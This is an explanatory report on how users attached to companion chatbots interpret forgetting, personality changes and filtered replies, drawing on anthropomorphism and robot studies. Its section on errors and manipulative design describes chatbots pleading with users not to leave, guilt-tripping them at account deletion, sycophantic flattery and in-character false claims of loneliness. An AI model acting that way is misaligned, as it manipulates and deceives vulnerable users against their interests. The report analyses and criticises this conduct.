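# How Emotionally Attached Users Interpret and Explain AI Failures

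## Companion chatbots, how they fail, and the kinds of explanation users give

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI program that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold for that purpose, but users also grow close to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Like other software, these programs sometimes malfunction. They may lose information, change their tone overnight or produce replies that make no sense. Users who have become attached to a chatbot often explain such a failure by its supposed feelings or character, whereas an engineer would look for a memory limit, a filter or an update. The explanation users choose influences what they do next.

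### Companion chatbots and their users

ELIZA, the first chatbot, depended on its users to make sense of its lapses. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the mid-1960s. The program used fixed rules to turn typed statements into questions, and its script imitated a psychiatric interview. Weizenbaum chose that setting because an interviewer can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, rather than concluding that he knows nothing about boats. Holohan and Müller recount in *Beyond humanism* (2024) that Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Researchers now call the habit of crediting a program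 with human understanding the Eliza effect. Weizenbaum considered it delusional, but Holohan and Müller argue that most users of companion chatbots know they are talking to a machine and form a relationship with it anyway.

Replika, one of the earliest commercial companion apps, appeared in 2017. Its maker, Luka, reportedly built it as a digital monument to a dead friend of co-founder Eugenia Kuyda, according to Vidler and Middleweek's *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026). Replika now claims more than 42 million users, according to Singapore Management University, and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million monthly users, more than half of them under 24. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) cites survey results in which up to 19 percent of US adults had used AI for romance or sex. These figures probably include many people who tried a chatbot once and left.

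Attached users of general assistants are harder to count, because few people sign up to ChatGPT for a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined a Reddit community where people discuss their AI partners, many of them on ChatGPT, and found that nearly 17 percent of the discussion concerned model updates and loss. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Replika users used their chatbots in overlapping ways, but the strength of the bond may differ. In one study that Harvard describes, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated theirs as less close than their human relationships. The product may not be the cause of that gap, because people who want a companion are more likely to choose Replika.

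Chang and colleagues filtered 1.38 million Reddit posts down to 3,383 in which the writers plainly described their own romantic or sexual involvement with an AI. Between 2017 and 2025, the topics shifted from happy accounts of intimacy towards platform rules, technical issues and consequences offline.

### How a chatbot produces a reply, and where it can fail

A companion chatbot is built around a language model, a large neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The software has the model compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) stress in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that the model's weights, the numbers that turn input into output, are the same for every user of a product and do not change when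 someone talks to it. The model computes each reply afresh, so anything the chatbot appears to know about a user has to be in the text that the software supplies at that moment. The software assembles that text from several parts.

The first part is the persona, the written instructions that set the chatbot's name, age, history and manner. The company or the user can edit these instructions, which are ordinary text. A chatbot with an elaborate life story can run on the same model as one with no name. If someone changes the instructions, or if two of them conflict, the chatbot's character shifts or contradicts itself.

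Many products also store memories, saving facts or summaries in a separate file and adding some of them to the input when they seem relevant. The software may fail to save a fact, save a garbled summary, fail to retrieve a memory, or retrieve a correct one at a bad time. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a role-play in which a companion dropped a life-or-death conflict to soothe a fear of thunder that it had on file. A participant in the same research, who builds custom characters for long stories, complained of a companion that "he does not weigh things up".

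Products also differ in what they store. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined a set of companion and assistant systems and found that both had much the same memory machinery, but that companion systems kept more of the history of the relationship. One of them, Miru, stores the user's own statements along with conclusions the model draws about the user from the dialogue. A wrong conclusion can affect every later reply.

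The recent conversation is the part with a hard limit. A context window is the amount of text a language model can take into account at one time. Suppose, as an illustration, that the window is 4,000 tokens, that the persona instructions take up 500 of them, and that one exchange (a message and its reply) averages 100. The number of exchanges that fit is then

(4,000 − 500) / 100 = 35.

When the 36th exchange comes in, the first drops out. A user who mentions her mother's death in the third exchange can get replies that reflect it through the 37th. From the 38th on, her message is missing from the input, and the chatbot may ask how her mother is. Stored memories can prevent this, but they also take up room, and 500 tokens of them would cut the capacity to 30 exchanges. Current models accept far more text, so the loss comes much later, though a company may send only part of the history to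 save computing costs.

The persona instructions stay in the context window throughout, so the chatbot keeps its affectionate tone even after the mention of the death has dropped out. A word processor that lost a page would look broken, but nothing on the screen shows that the chatbot has lost this information, so it looks careless instead.

Some failures come from the model itself. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same message can get a tender reply one evening and a flat one the next. Training also leaves general tendencies such as sycophancy, where the model agrees with or flatters the user even when that makes its replies less accurate. A company can also alter how a chatbot behaves while keeping its name, through an update, replacement, rerouting or new filter. This report calls any such alteration a model change. The best-known cases, involving Replika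 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, set off widespread grief.

Filters outside the model check the user's message or the draft reply against the company's rules. They may block it, substitute a stock sentence, or pass the conversation to a different model. To the user, a warm partner suddenly sounds like customer service. Users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) called such replies out of character and distinguished their own companion from the stock chatbot that seemed to have replaced it.

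Some companions also appear to start conversations themselves. Fabes and colleagues explain that a separate scheduling system, activated by a timer or another trigger, prompts the model to write a message, such as one checking in on the user. The model can send a cheerful good-morning message on the day of a funeral if the prompt doesn't mention the funeral.

How often each kind of failure occurs is not well known. The largest count predates the wide use of large language models. Vidler and Middleweek used keywords to sort 14,081 posts and comments from Replika's Reddit forum, written between March 2017 and the end of 2020. They found 3,126 about functional errors such as failed logins and crashes, 2,868 about language (users complained above all that replies felt "scripted"), 1,800 about poor grasp of context and 866 about lost progress after resets. Some posts about context described companions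 that kept asking about dead relatives.

About half of all the records contained intimate language such as "I love", and 976 of these also reported an error. Those 976 were slightly more positive in tone than posts that only reported an error, which Vidler and Middleweek take as a sign that people were expressing love and pain together. But the scoring tool rates text by its words and counts "love" as positive whatever the writer feels, which weakens that inference and makes the complaints themselves better evidence than the scores.

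### Folk theories, anthropomorphism and attachment

Users see almost none of this machinery, so they rely on folk theories, which are informal accounts they form and share of how a system works and why it behaves as it does. "It forgets things after about a day" and "she goes quiet when I talk about my ex" are both folk theories. The second also involves anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states or traits to something that is not human. Mental explanations attribute a failure to the chatbot's supposed emotion, coping or personality, while mechanical explanations attribute it to software, such as a memory limit, a model change, a filter or chance in text generation.

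Fabes and colleagues argue that users' folk theories about companion chatbots are usually right about what happens but wrong about why. Users correctly notice that the chatbot's replies have adapted to them, but they infer that it has changed inwardly, as a friend would, when the change is in a set of editable files. Memory is especially important in this account because people take being remembered as evidence that they mattered. By the same logic, a lapse of memory would suggest that they did not. Fabes and colleagues base their argument on an analysis of how the systems work, and they acknowledge that little research has tested whether users distinguish inward change from a change in stored files.

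Emotional attachment here means a lasting bond in which the user seeks comfort from the chatbot and is distressed by its loss. Whether this is equivalent to attachment between people is disputed. The classic definition comes from the psychiatrist John Bowlby. *AI in Psychotherapy* summarises his 1969 account as saying that a person seeks closeness to an attachment figure, suffers when separated from them, feels safe in their presence and uses them as a secure base from which to explore. *Human-AI attachment* reports that some scholars want chatbot studies to keep strictly to Bowlby's definition and complain that much of the field has drifted from it.

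Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), psychologists who study couples and friendships, accept in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that a person and a chatbot can influence each other, that they can talk often and about many things, and that people can perceive the replies as supportive. They consider these some, but not all, of the characteristic features of a close relationship. Julian De Freitas goes much further and, according to Harvard's account of his work, calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". His reason is that they answer individually, at any hour, and with little risk of rejection, which celebrities and treasured objects cannot do and few people can.

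Part of the disagreement comes from how attachment is measured. Silicon Canals reports a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States in which at least a third showed one or more attachment-related behaviours towards chatbots. These behaviours included using polite social language, which is far from attachment as Bowlby described it. The survey also found that 21 percent named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets, which is better evidence of attachment.

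Scales designed for AI attachment are stricter but still differ from the classic idea. The psychologists Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a 15-item scale in five studies with 1,259 participants. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* lists its three components: emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Distress at separation is not among them. Other researchers have drawn on theories of love or addiction, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review, found both approaches among only six studies of emotional dependence on AI. Lonely and anxious people report more dependence, but *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that the studies behind this finding measured people only once and cannot show which came first.

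We can study how users explain failures without resolving much of this dispute. A person who turns to a chatbot for comfort and dreads losing it has a reason to care why it forgot something, whether or not the bond counts as attachment in Bowlby's sense.

### Errors, manipulative design and in-character falsehoods

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it begs her to stay because it has been alone all day, even though they talked at lunch. That message could have at least three different causes.

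It could be an error. The lunchtime conversation may have dropped out of the context window, so the input no longer included any of it.

A chatbot's failure could be manipulative design, meaning behaviour that steers users against their own interests, whether the maker intended it or training produced it as a by-product. A company might instruct the chatbot to delay goodbyes. Neuroscience News, reporting on the research behind Shen, Huang and colleagues' *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), gives a related example, messages that appeal to users' guilt when they delete an account. Training can also produce such behaviour without anyone planning it, as it can with sycophancy. Fabes and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which human raters, and the automated systems that imitate their ratings in training, sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed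 the user's belief to an accurate one.

Or the message could be a false statement that fits the persona. If the instructions describe a devoted, clingy lover, the model is likely to write that it spent the day waiting and lonely. The software is doing its job, as a novelist is when a character lies. Fabes and colleagues say plainly that nobody waits or misses anyone between messages.

The user sees the same words whatever the cause, and she mostly lacks the evidence to tell the causes apart. If the plea disappears when she reminds the chatbot of their lunch, lost context is a good guess. If it disappears when she edits the persona, the persona probably produced it. If companions with different personas all plead when users leave, the product itself may be the cause, but establishing that takes many users or access to the company's instructions. The causes can also overlap, since a company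 may write a clingy persona to keep people talking.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. An error needs to be fixed. According to *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, pressuring customers to act against their own interests, perhaps for the company's profit, would conflict with consumer-protection doctrines on undue influence. In-character pleading calls for a design change. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers, advises makers to ensure that a chatbot expresses no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

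### Six explanations of one failure

Users can explain the same failure in very different ways. For example, a chatbot might ask how a user's mother is doing, a month after they discussed her funeral. The table lists six explanations the user might reach and the response each one invites. The last column assumes that the message about the funeral had simply dropped out of the context window. The table organises possible explanations and is not a research finding. Its rows overlap, and a user may hold several of these views at once.

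| Kind of explanation | What the user supposes | Response it invites | Effect if the message dropped out of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | The chatbot is too upset to face the subject | Soothe it | None, unless the user mentions the death again while doing so |
| Coping | It has shut the memory away to protect itself | Give it time | None |
| Personality | It is scatterbrained or self-absorbed | Accept it | None |
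| Interference by the company | The company erased or blocked the memory | Protest | None directly, though the company might improve the memory feature |
| Hidden human operator | A person is typing and did not read the earlier messages | Feel watched, and say less | None |
| Mechanical cause | The fact is no longer in the text the model receives | Troubleshoot or report | Restating the fact brings it back; saving it as a memory may keep it |

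The first row leads to role-taking, or acting as if the chatbot had needs and feelings that the user must look after. A user who comforts the chatbot will probably get a grateful answer, because thanks are a likely continuation of comforting words. That answer looks like proof that the chatbot was upset, but the death may still be missing from the chatbot's input ten exchanges later.

Explanations that blame the company are partly mental. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, one user wrote of a platform update that "They wiped" the companion's memories of the relationship. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5, participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) perceived their companions as less autonomous, almost as if the company were silencing them. Such users may be right that a company's decision caused the change. The mental part of their explanation is the idea that the companion is still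 itself but unable to speak.

The best-documented case of a user believing that a hidden human was writing a chatbot's messages is a psychiatric one, and it isn't evidence about ordinary users. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old woman who came to believe that her husband was secretly writing her chatbot's replies. She believed this because the replies closely matched what she longed to hear from him, not because the chatbot had malfunctioned. Her technical training as a software developer did not protect her. She was also severely short of sleep and under heavy strain at home, and her symptoms receded over some weeks of treatment, which included medication, rest and an explanation of how such systems work. Some participants in *Digital Companionship* had a milder worry that didn't involve a hidden person. They feared that the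 chatbot could see medical or banking details they had never given it.

Mechanical explanations can also be wrong. A user who blames the context window when a filter removed the subject will restate the fact without fixing the problem. In some products, mechanical explanations and explanations in human terms overlap by design. *A Life of Its Own* describes Ombre Brain, a memory component that treats forgetting as a model of how memories fade. A user who says such a companion forgets the way people do has described part of its software fairly well.

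## Why a malfunction invites an explanation in terms of a mind

People were explaining machines' behavior by their supposed moods long before companion chatbots existed. A driver may plead with a car that won't start but give its feelings no thought when it does. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, uses a similar example in an article from the university's business school, Chicago Booth, to show that people don't anthropomorphize an object all the time. Failure seems to prompt them to do it. Most research on why this happens used gadgets and robots that were new to the participants, so applying it to people who love a chatbot requires some inference.

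### Three sources of anthropomorphism

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphize. The factors are how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how strongly a person needs to predict and control what happens, and how much the person wants company.

People know so much about humans that this knowledge comes to mind easily. Young children understand people before they understand animals, so they reason about animals as if they were people, and do this less as they learn more. Adults do the same with unfamiliar things, especially things that have a face, a voice or a name. Chatbots also use language, and *LLMorphism* (2026) points out that for most of history open-ended, meaningful language came almost entirely from people, which makes it natural to guess that a chatbot has a mind. According to *Anthropomorphism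 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), users also bring many expectations about people to a model presented as a companion. A user whose companion turns cold after months of affection may never have heard of an output filter, but she has known people to turn cold because they were tired, hurt or hiding something.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that a model's warmth and cognitive empathy (its apparent grasp of what someone thinks and feels) predicted how humanlike people considered it, while its competence did not. Forgetting something makes a chatbot less competent but not necessarily less warm. If the finding carries over to companions, a chatbot that forgets a user's mother has died and asks lovingly how she is would still seem almost as human as before.

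People can explain a malfunction using what they know about software instead of what they know about people. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained a small language model. Afterwards they explained its problems less often as the behaviour of an autonomous agent and more often by its data and training. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the belief that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. However, these students had no bond with the model. An attached user may know how chatbots work and still not think of it when her own companion hurts her.

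Psychologists call the need to predict and control one's surroundings effectance motivation. Attached users probably feel this need strongly, since they rely on the chatbot for comfort and don't know how it will behave. The explanation "She goes quiet when I talk about my ex" gives a user a prediction and a way to act on it, which "The company changed something" does not.

Epley considers the need for company the most important of the three factors. In research that Chicago Booth describes, lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to objects such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner. People were also more likely to describe animals as sympathetic and considerate when the researchers made them feel lonely, for example with films. Attributing a malfunction to a mental state, such as a bad mood, can keep an attached user's relationship with the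 AI intact because the user can still see it as a partner.

But the need for company doesn't always favour an explanation in terms of a mind. A user whose companion says that it never loved her has a motive to blame a filter or a bad update. The theory therefore predicts more clearly that an attached user will want an explanation than it predicts which one she will choose.

### Experiments with unpredictable machines

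*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports six studies on the role of the need to predict. The one closest to a chatbot malfunction concerned ordinary computers. The researchers asked 49 undergraduates how often their computer or its software had problems and how far it appeared to "have a mind of its own". The more problems students reported, the more their computer seemed to them to have a mind, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In another group of 63 students, who rated whether the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34.

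These relationships are moderate, and they don't show that malfunctions caused the attributions. Waytz and colleagues mention other possibilities, including how well the students understood computers. A student who knows little about computers may have more trouble with them and also know fewer technical explanations. The question may also have partly measured malfunction twice, because "It has a mind of its own" is a common complaint about a machine that malfunctions.

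The researchers tested for cause and effect by varying either how predictable a machine was or how much participants wanted to predict it. In the table, a rating of 1 means the participant saw no mind at all. The effect size d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread, and r is a correlation.

| Machine | Participants | Comparison | Average rating of mind | Reported effect size |
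|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 gadgets, from written descriptions | 32 | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.02 or 1.69 out of 7 | d = 1.03 |
| 32 gadgets, rated in a brain scanner | 23 | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.73 or 1.58 out of 5 | d = 1.36 |
| On-screen robot that answered questions | 55 | Even mix of yes and no, mostly yes, or mostly no | 1.87, 1.57 or 1.26 out of 5 | r = 0.34 |
| Robot in videos | 63 | Paid to predict it, or not | 2.20 or 1.65 out of 7 | d = 0.56 |

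For one gadget, Clocky, some participants read that its owner could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would simply do one or the other. The researchers told everyone to take the questions literally. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher on mind but lower on attractiveness and efficiency, so they weren't just rating machines they liked more highly. However, the gap in mind ratings was only a third of a point. That is about a third of the standard deviation in ratings between people, far less than the reported d suggests.

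The scanner study addressed the worry that participants were speaking figuratively. When they rated unpredictable gadgets, they showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region people use when thinking about other minds. The region also has other functions, including processing rewards, so activity there can't establish that anyone believed a gadget was conscious. Waytz and colleagues strengthened their case by showing that the region's activity was correlated with activity in other areas people use to think about minds.

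The on-screen robot is the closest to a chatbot. Visitors to a Chicago museum asked it ten yes-or-no questions of their own, and a program answered at random. Visitors who got an even mix of yes and no attributed more mind to the robot than the other two groups combined, but the difference was clear only against the group that got mostly no. Visitors liked all three versions about equally.

In the video study, the robot did the same things for everyone. Half the participants had to guess what it would do next and earned a dollar for each correct guess, and this led them to see more mind in it. The two groups' ratings of its strength and usefulness did not differ significantly, but the study could not establish that the incentive affected ratings of mind more than other ratings.

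When Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people, 62 percent said that predictable movement was more typical of a human than erratic movement. This is some evidence against the explanation that erratic things remind people of humans because people think of humans as erratic.

The last study tested the reverse, whether describing something in human terms makes it seem easier to understand and predict. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers asked each person to describe two of them in human terms and the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. People felt that they understood and could predict the ones they had described in human terms somewhat better. The researchers did not test whether they actually could. If an explanation in terms of a mind relieves puzzlement whether or not it is right, an attached user who has one has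 less reason to keep looking for the cause of a failure.

The average ratings were all below the midpoint of their scales, most of them well below. Unpredictability moved people from seeing almost no mind to seeing slightly more, in machines they had known for only minutes. Attached users, by contrast, know from long experience how their companion normally talks, so a single odd reply may surprise them far more than a random answer from a museum robot, though none of the six studies measured this.

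### Why a breakdown may not change the user's stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer reasons from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as an agent with beliefs and desires and expects it to act rationally on them.

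Dennett's favourite example was a chess-playing computer. Nobody can follow its circuits during a game, and few opponents know its program, so the best way to play against it is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. This works until the computer malfunctions. If it moves a rook diagonally, its opponent stops wondering what it is planning and asks what is wrong with the program.

A breakdown should have the same effect on a chatbot user. No sensible combination of beliefs and desires would lead a loving partner to ask how someone's mother is a month after discussing her funeral. The user should then look for an explanation in the companion's memory rather than its motives.

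A user may keep taking the intentional stance toward a malfunctioning companion partly because people are often forgetful, moody and evasive too, and we explain that behavior in terms of their minds. A breakdown in a chess program is obvious because the program has one goal and a short list of legal moves. A companion has a written persona with a past and a temperament, so the user can nearly always find a mental state, such as grief, denial or absent-mindedness, that would fit what it said, and hardly any reply can force her to drop the stance.

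The chatbot also keeps writing in the same fluent, affectionate prose when it malfunctions, so whatever prompted her to assume it has a mind is still there.

The design stance is also hard to adopt because it requires some idea of the design. Seeing more of the model's output doesn't necessarily help. Some models write out a reasoning text before they answer, and many people think it shows how the model reached its reply. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people to work out how the steps in such texts depended on one another. They were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 percent. Even where large majorities chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time. Agreement among users is therefore weak evidence that they understand what a model is doing, even when a whole forum agrees about why companions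 have changed.

Changing stance also means a loss for an attached user, who has to think of her partner as a product, at least for a while. A chess player loses nothing by treating the computer as a faulty program.

People who already have another explanation for a malfunction often use it. Waytz and colleagues note that the need to make sense of something should lead to anthropomorphism only if no more suitable idea comes to mind first. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people how they would react to various chatbot errors. For biased answers, 40 percent of the reactions amounted to calling the bias a minor error. For invented facts, people mostly wrote about trusting the chatbot less or using it differently. Although the errors were hypothetical and the questions weren't about a companion, the answers suggest that an error alone doesn't make most people think of a mind.

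### What a mental explanation commits the user to

Explanations that refer to a mind differ in how much they assume about it. The psychologist Bertram Malle, who studies everyday explanations of behaviour, distinguishes reasons from causes. A reason is a belief or desire in light of which someone chose to act. People give reasons for what they think someone did on purpose and causes for everything else. A cause can also be mental, as when sadness makes a person lose the thread of a conversation without choosing to.

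Suppose a chatbot drops a painful subject. A user could explain this by a reason ("He changed the subject because he wanted to spare me"), a mental cause ("He lost track because he was upset") or a mechanical cause ("The message fell out of the context window"). The personality explanations described earlier mostly provide background, since a trait such as thoughtlessness can account for either a slip or a deliberate act.

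Users assume the most about a chatbot's mind when they explain its behavior by giving a reason. Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people call an action intentional when they think the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would bring it about, intended to act, was aware of acting and had the skill to do it. A user who says that her companion pretended to forget the funeral in order to test her has assumed all of this. She has also assumed that it remembers the funeral, because it couldn't pretend to forget something it had really forgotten. Even the gentler explanation, that it was too upset to face the subject, implies that the death still affects it.

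She could check this by asking an open question, such as "What did I tell you about my mother last month?" That reveals less than "Don't you remember that she died?", which puts the missing fact back into the model's input.

People also respond differently to reasons than to causes. They argue with someone's reasons, and they blame or forgive the person for acting on them. They show patience and care to someone who made a mistake because of exhaustion or grief. Role-taking, in which the user looks after the chatbot's supposed needs, therefore fits a mental cause better than a reason. A user who thinks her companion hurt her deliberately is more likely to demand an apology.

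People look for reasons behind some malfunctions more than others. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) summarises an argument about littering. If a man drops an empty container in a bin, people put it down to custom, but if he drops it in the street, they conclude that he is lazy or doesn't care. By the same logic, we would expect most users to treat a failed login as a technical matter but to look for a motive when an AI forgets a funeral, because that breaks a rule about how people treat each other.

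### Robots that failed, cheated and lied

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, observed children there meeting two robots in 2001. Kismet, a head with an expressive face, babbled like an infant, and Cog was a torso with moving arms. Both often failed to respond. In Turkle's account, many children decided that a silent robot must be ill or deaf. In Malle's terms, illness and deafness are causes, and they excuse the robot from blame, but only something alive can be ill. Brian Scassellati, one of Cog's builders, showed some of the children how it worked, and many still treated it as a creature. Turkle had no comparison group, so her observations document the children's explanations but can't show how much the failures contributed to them.

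Many adults who had grown fond of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, also wrote about it as if it had a mind. In 2003 Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman published an analysis of 6,438 posts from online AIBO forums. About 60 percent of the members they studied credited the dog with some kind of agency, such as intentions or feelings, but members seldom suggested that it had rights or deserved moral respect. This is good evidence that owners attributed minds to AIBO, but the researchers did not compare working dogs with broken ones.

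In a 2010 study by Elaine Short, Scassellati and others, people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that sometimes cheated, either by announcing that it had won a round it had lost or by changing its hand gesture to win. Yasuda and colleagues report that players spoke more to the cheating robot and saw more agency in it, most of all when it changed its gesture. This may be because a wrong announcement could be a software error, while changing a gesture just in time to win looks deliberate. *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) describes the same results more cautiously, as suggesting that players attributed mental states to the robot more when it cheated. Speaking to a robot is weak evidence of believing that it has a mind, since people also shout at printers without believing that printers have minds.

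Yasuda and colleagues then tested whether rude behaviour in general leads people to see a robot as having a mind. Eighty people played 30 rounds of a game against a robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. Depending on the group, the robot twice cheated, swore, insulted the player or, as a control, stretched its hand. Swearing and insults mostly made people laugh, while cheating made them angry, confused or surprised. In written answers, only the players whose robot had cheated were significantly more likely than the control group to describe it as an agent or to mention its beliefs, intentions or desires. The experiment was too small to establish that cheating and insults differ in this effect. It also found no significant difference in whether players attributed emotions to the robot, which makes it harder to apply to companion users, many of whom talk about feelings.

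Ullman and colleagues used videos of the board game Battleship to compare a cheating robot with a cheating human. Among the 179 people whose answers they kept, cheating raised the average rating of the human player's intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81 out of 7, but the robot's only from 4.91 to 5.29. Cheating also made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so.

People can even treat a robot's false statement as a lie when a counting error would explain it. Live Science describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie gave students the wrong total for a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65 percent of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable, though less so than they would have held a person. The philosopher Kneer asked 399 people about a lying robot and found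 that they were willing to attribute to it an intention to deceive.

There is some evidence that errors make a robot seem more humanlike, but that is not the same as people thinking it has beliefs and feelings. In 2013, Maha Salem and colleagues had a robot give people instructions, either with speech alone or with speech and gestures. People liked the gesturing robot more and rated it as more humanlike, especially when some of its gestures contradicted its words, even though the mismatch made them do worse at the task.

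Nicole Mirnig and colleagues (2017) found that people liked a robot that made mistakes more than one that did not, but did not rate it as more humanlike or more intelligent. In the gadget study by Waytz and colleagues, people saw more mind in unpredictable machines but found them less attractive. Waytz and colleagues suggest that seeing a mind in a tool may make people like it less, because a tool with a mind of its own is a nuisance, while seeing a mind in a pet or friend may make people like it more. If so, an attached user could see more mind in her companion after a lapse and also grow fonder of it, but nobody has tested this with a companion chatbot.

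### Tests with language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the unpredictability test directly by varying a language model's predictability, or making it malfunction, and then measuring how much mind people attribute to it. Two studies come close, but neither supports a simple rule that faults make people see a mind.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) used Dennett's three stances to write short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They showed each of 470 US adults one of the videos or none. People who watched the companion video rated language models' emotional capacities at 2.15 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.62 for everyone else. A few minutes of video therefore led people to attribute more feeling to language models, although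 the ratings stayed low.

The researchers repeated the study with 604 new participants, who also answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Six of Theta's eight answers were wrong, contradicted themselves or both. Some participants rated the mental capacities of language models before using Theta and others afterwards. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.41 compared with 5.83). Viewers of the tool video showed a similar drop. Ratings of emotional capacities didn't change. The drop in cognitive ratings is the opposite of what Waytz and colleagues' findings might suggest, but no group used a Theta without faults, so it may have come from using any chatbot to look up facts. Theta's errors, such as a self-contradictory answer about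 scuba diving, are also very different from a romantic chatbot turning cold.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) varied how much of the randomness in a model's output people could see. Each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, saw a single GPT-4 answer to a question and, at other points in the session, two sets of ten answers to the same question. The number of answers had no significant effect on how humanlike participants considered the model, but with so few people, only a very large effect would have shown up.

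The participants' comments suggest why an average might hide disagreement among them. One participant called ten conflicting answers to a logic puzzle "word salad". Another, who saw answers to the same puzzle, gave the model top marks for being lifelike because the answers differed. A third reasoned that a person asked the same question ten times wouldn't use the same words each time either.

An experiment with attached users would have to introduce lapses at random into companion chatbots they already care about, and record the users' explanations before the chatbot offers one. Doing this without their knowledge would cause the distress that makes the question important. Researchers could instead study a model change that a company makes anyway, if it reaches some users weeks before others.

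## How users explain forgetting and sudden changes of personality

Since 2023, companies have changed or closed several companion chatbots, often for all their users at once. Users' written accounts of these events and interviews about everyday forgetting are the best available evidence of how people explain failures in chatbots they already care about. Users tend to treat forgetting as a lapse by the same companion, but many doubt that it is the same companion when its personality changes overnight.

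### When a chatbot forgets

In the Leiden University master's thesis *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and Character.AI about times when the chatbot lost information they had given it. Seven had started using a chatbot to save time or get help with tasks such as schoolwork, and only two had wanted company from the start.

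Eleven of them described at least one lapse, and ten said they were annoyed or frustrated. How much a lapse upset them depended on what the chatbot had forgotten. One participant had been in a minor car crash and asked ChatGPT for a letter about it, but it kept writing from the other driver's point of view. This participant treated the lapse as a product fault, wondering how a program with so much computing power could fail at something as trivial as memory, but said that losing personal details would hurt more because "it feels like it is not listening".

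Six participants reported stronger feelings, such as hurt, disappointment or sadness, when the chatbot forgot something personal. One compared this to a sister forgetting a birthday. Another had spent at least 30 hours talking to one Character.AI bot and called it "a huge crutch" at the time it forgot.

A user can feel hurt by a lapse without attributing it to the chatbot's mind, or having any view about why it happened. "Forgot" can describe a person or software. Danisan quotes nobody who thought a chatbot had forgotten on purpose or suppressed a memory to protect itself. The phrase "not listening" comes closest to blaming the chatbot's attitude. The participant who had relied on the Character.AI bot spoke of treating such companions like "a human with dementia". This comparison excuses the chatbot from blame, much as the children in Turkle's research excused silent robots by supposing they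 were ill or deaf.

Affectionate talk did not go along with explaining lapses by the chatbot's mental states, either. One participant called ChatGPT a friend or even a daughter, but also "just a robot", and felt disappointed by its lapses for perhaps "a millisecond". Danisan concludes that people could be hurt by a chatbot's forgetting without believing that it was human.

Most participants repaired the conversation themselves. They repeated the lost facts, steered the story back on course, or opened a new chat and pasted in the background information. One copied old chats and condensed them into bullet points. Another said they insist on the correct version until the bot "believes" it, and abandon the bot if that fails. Restating a lost fact can work whatever the user thinks went wrong, so users can't tell from a successful repair whether their explanation was right.

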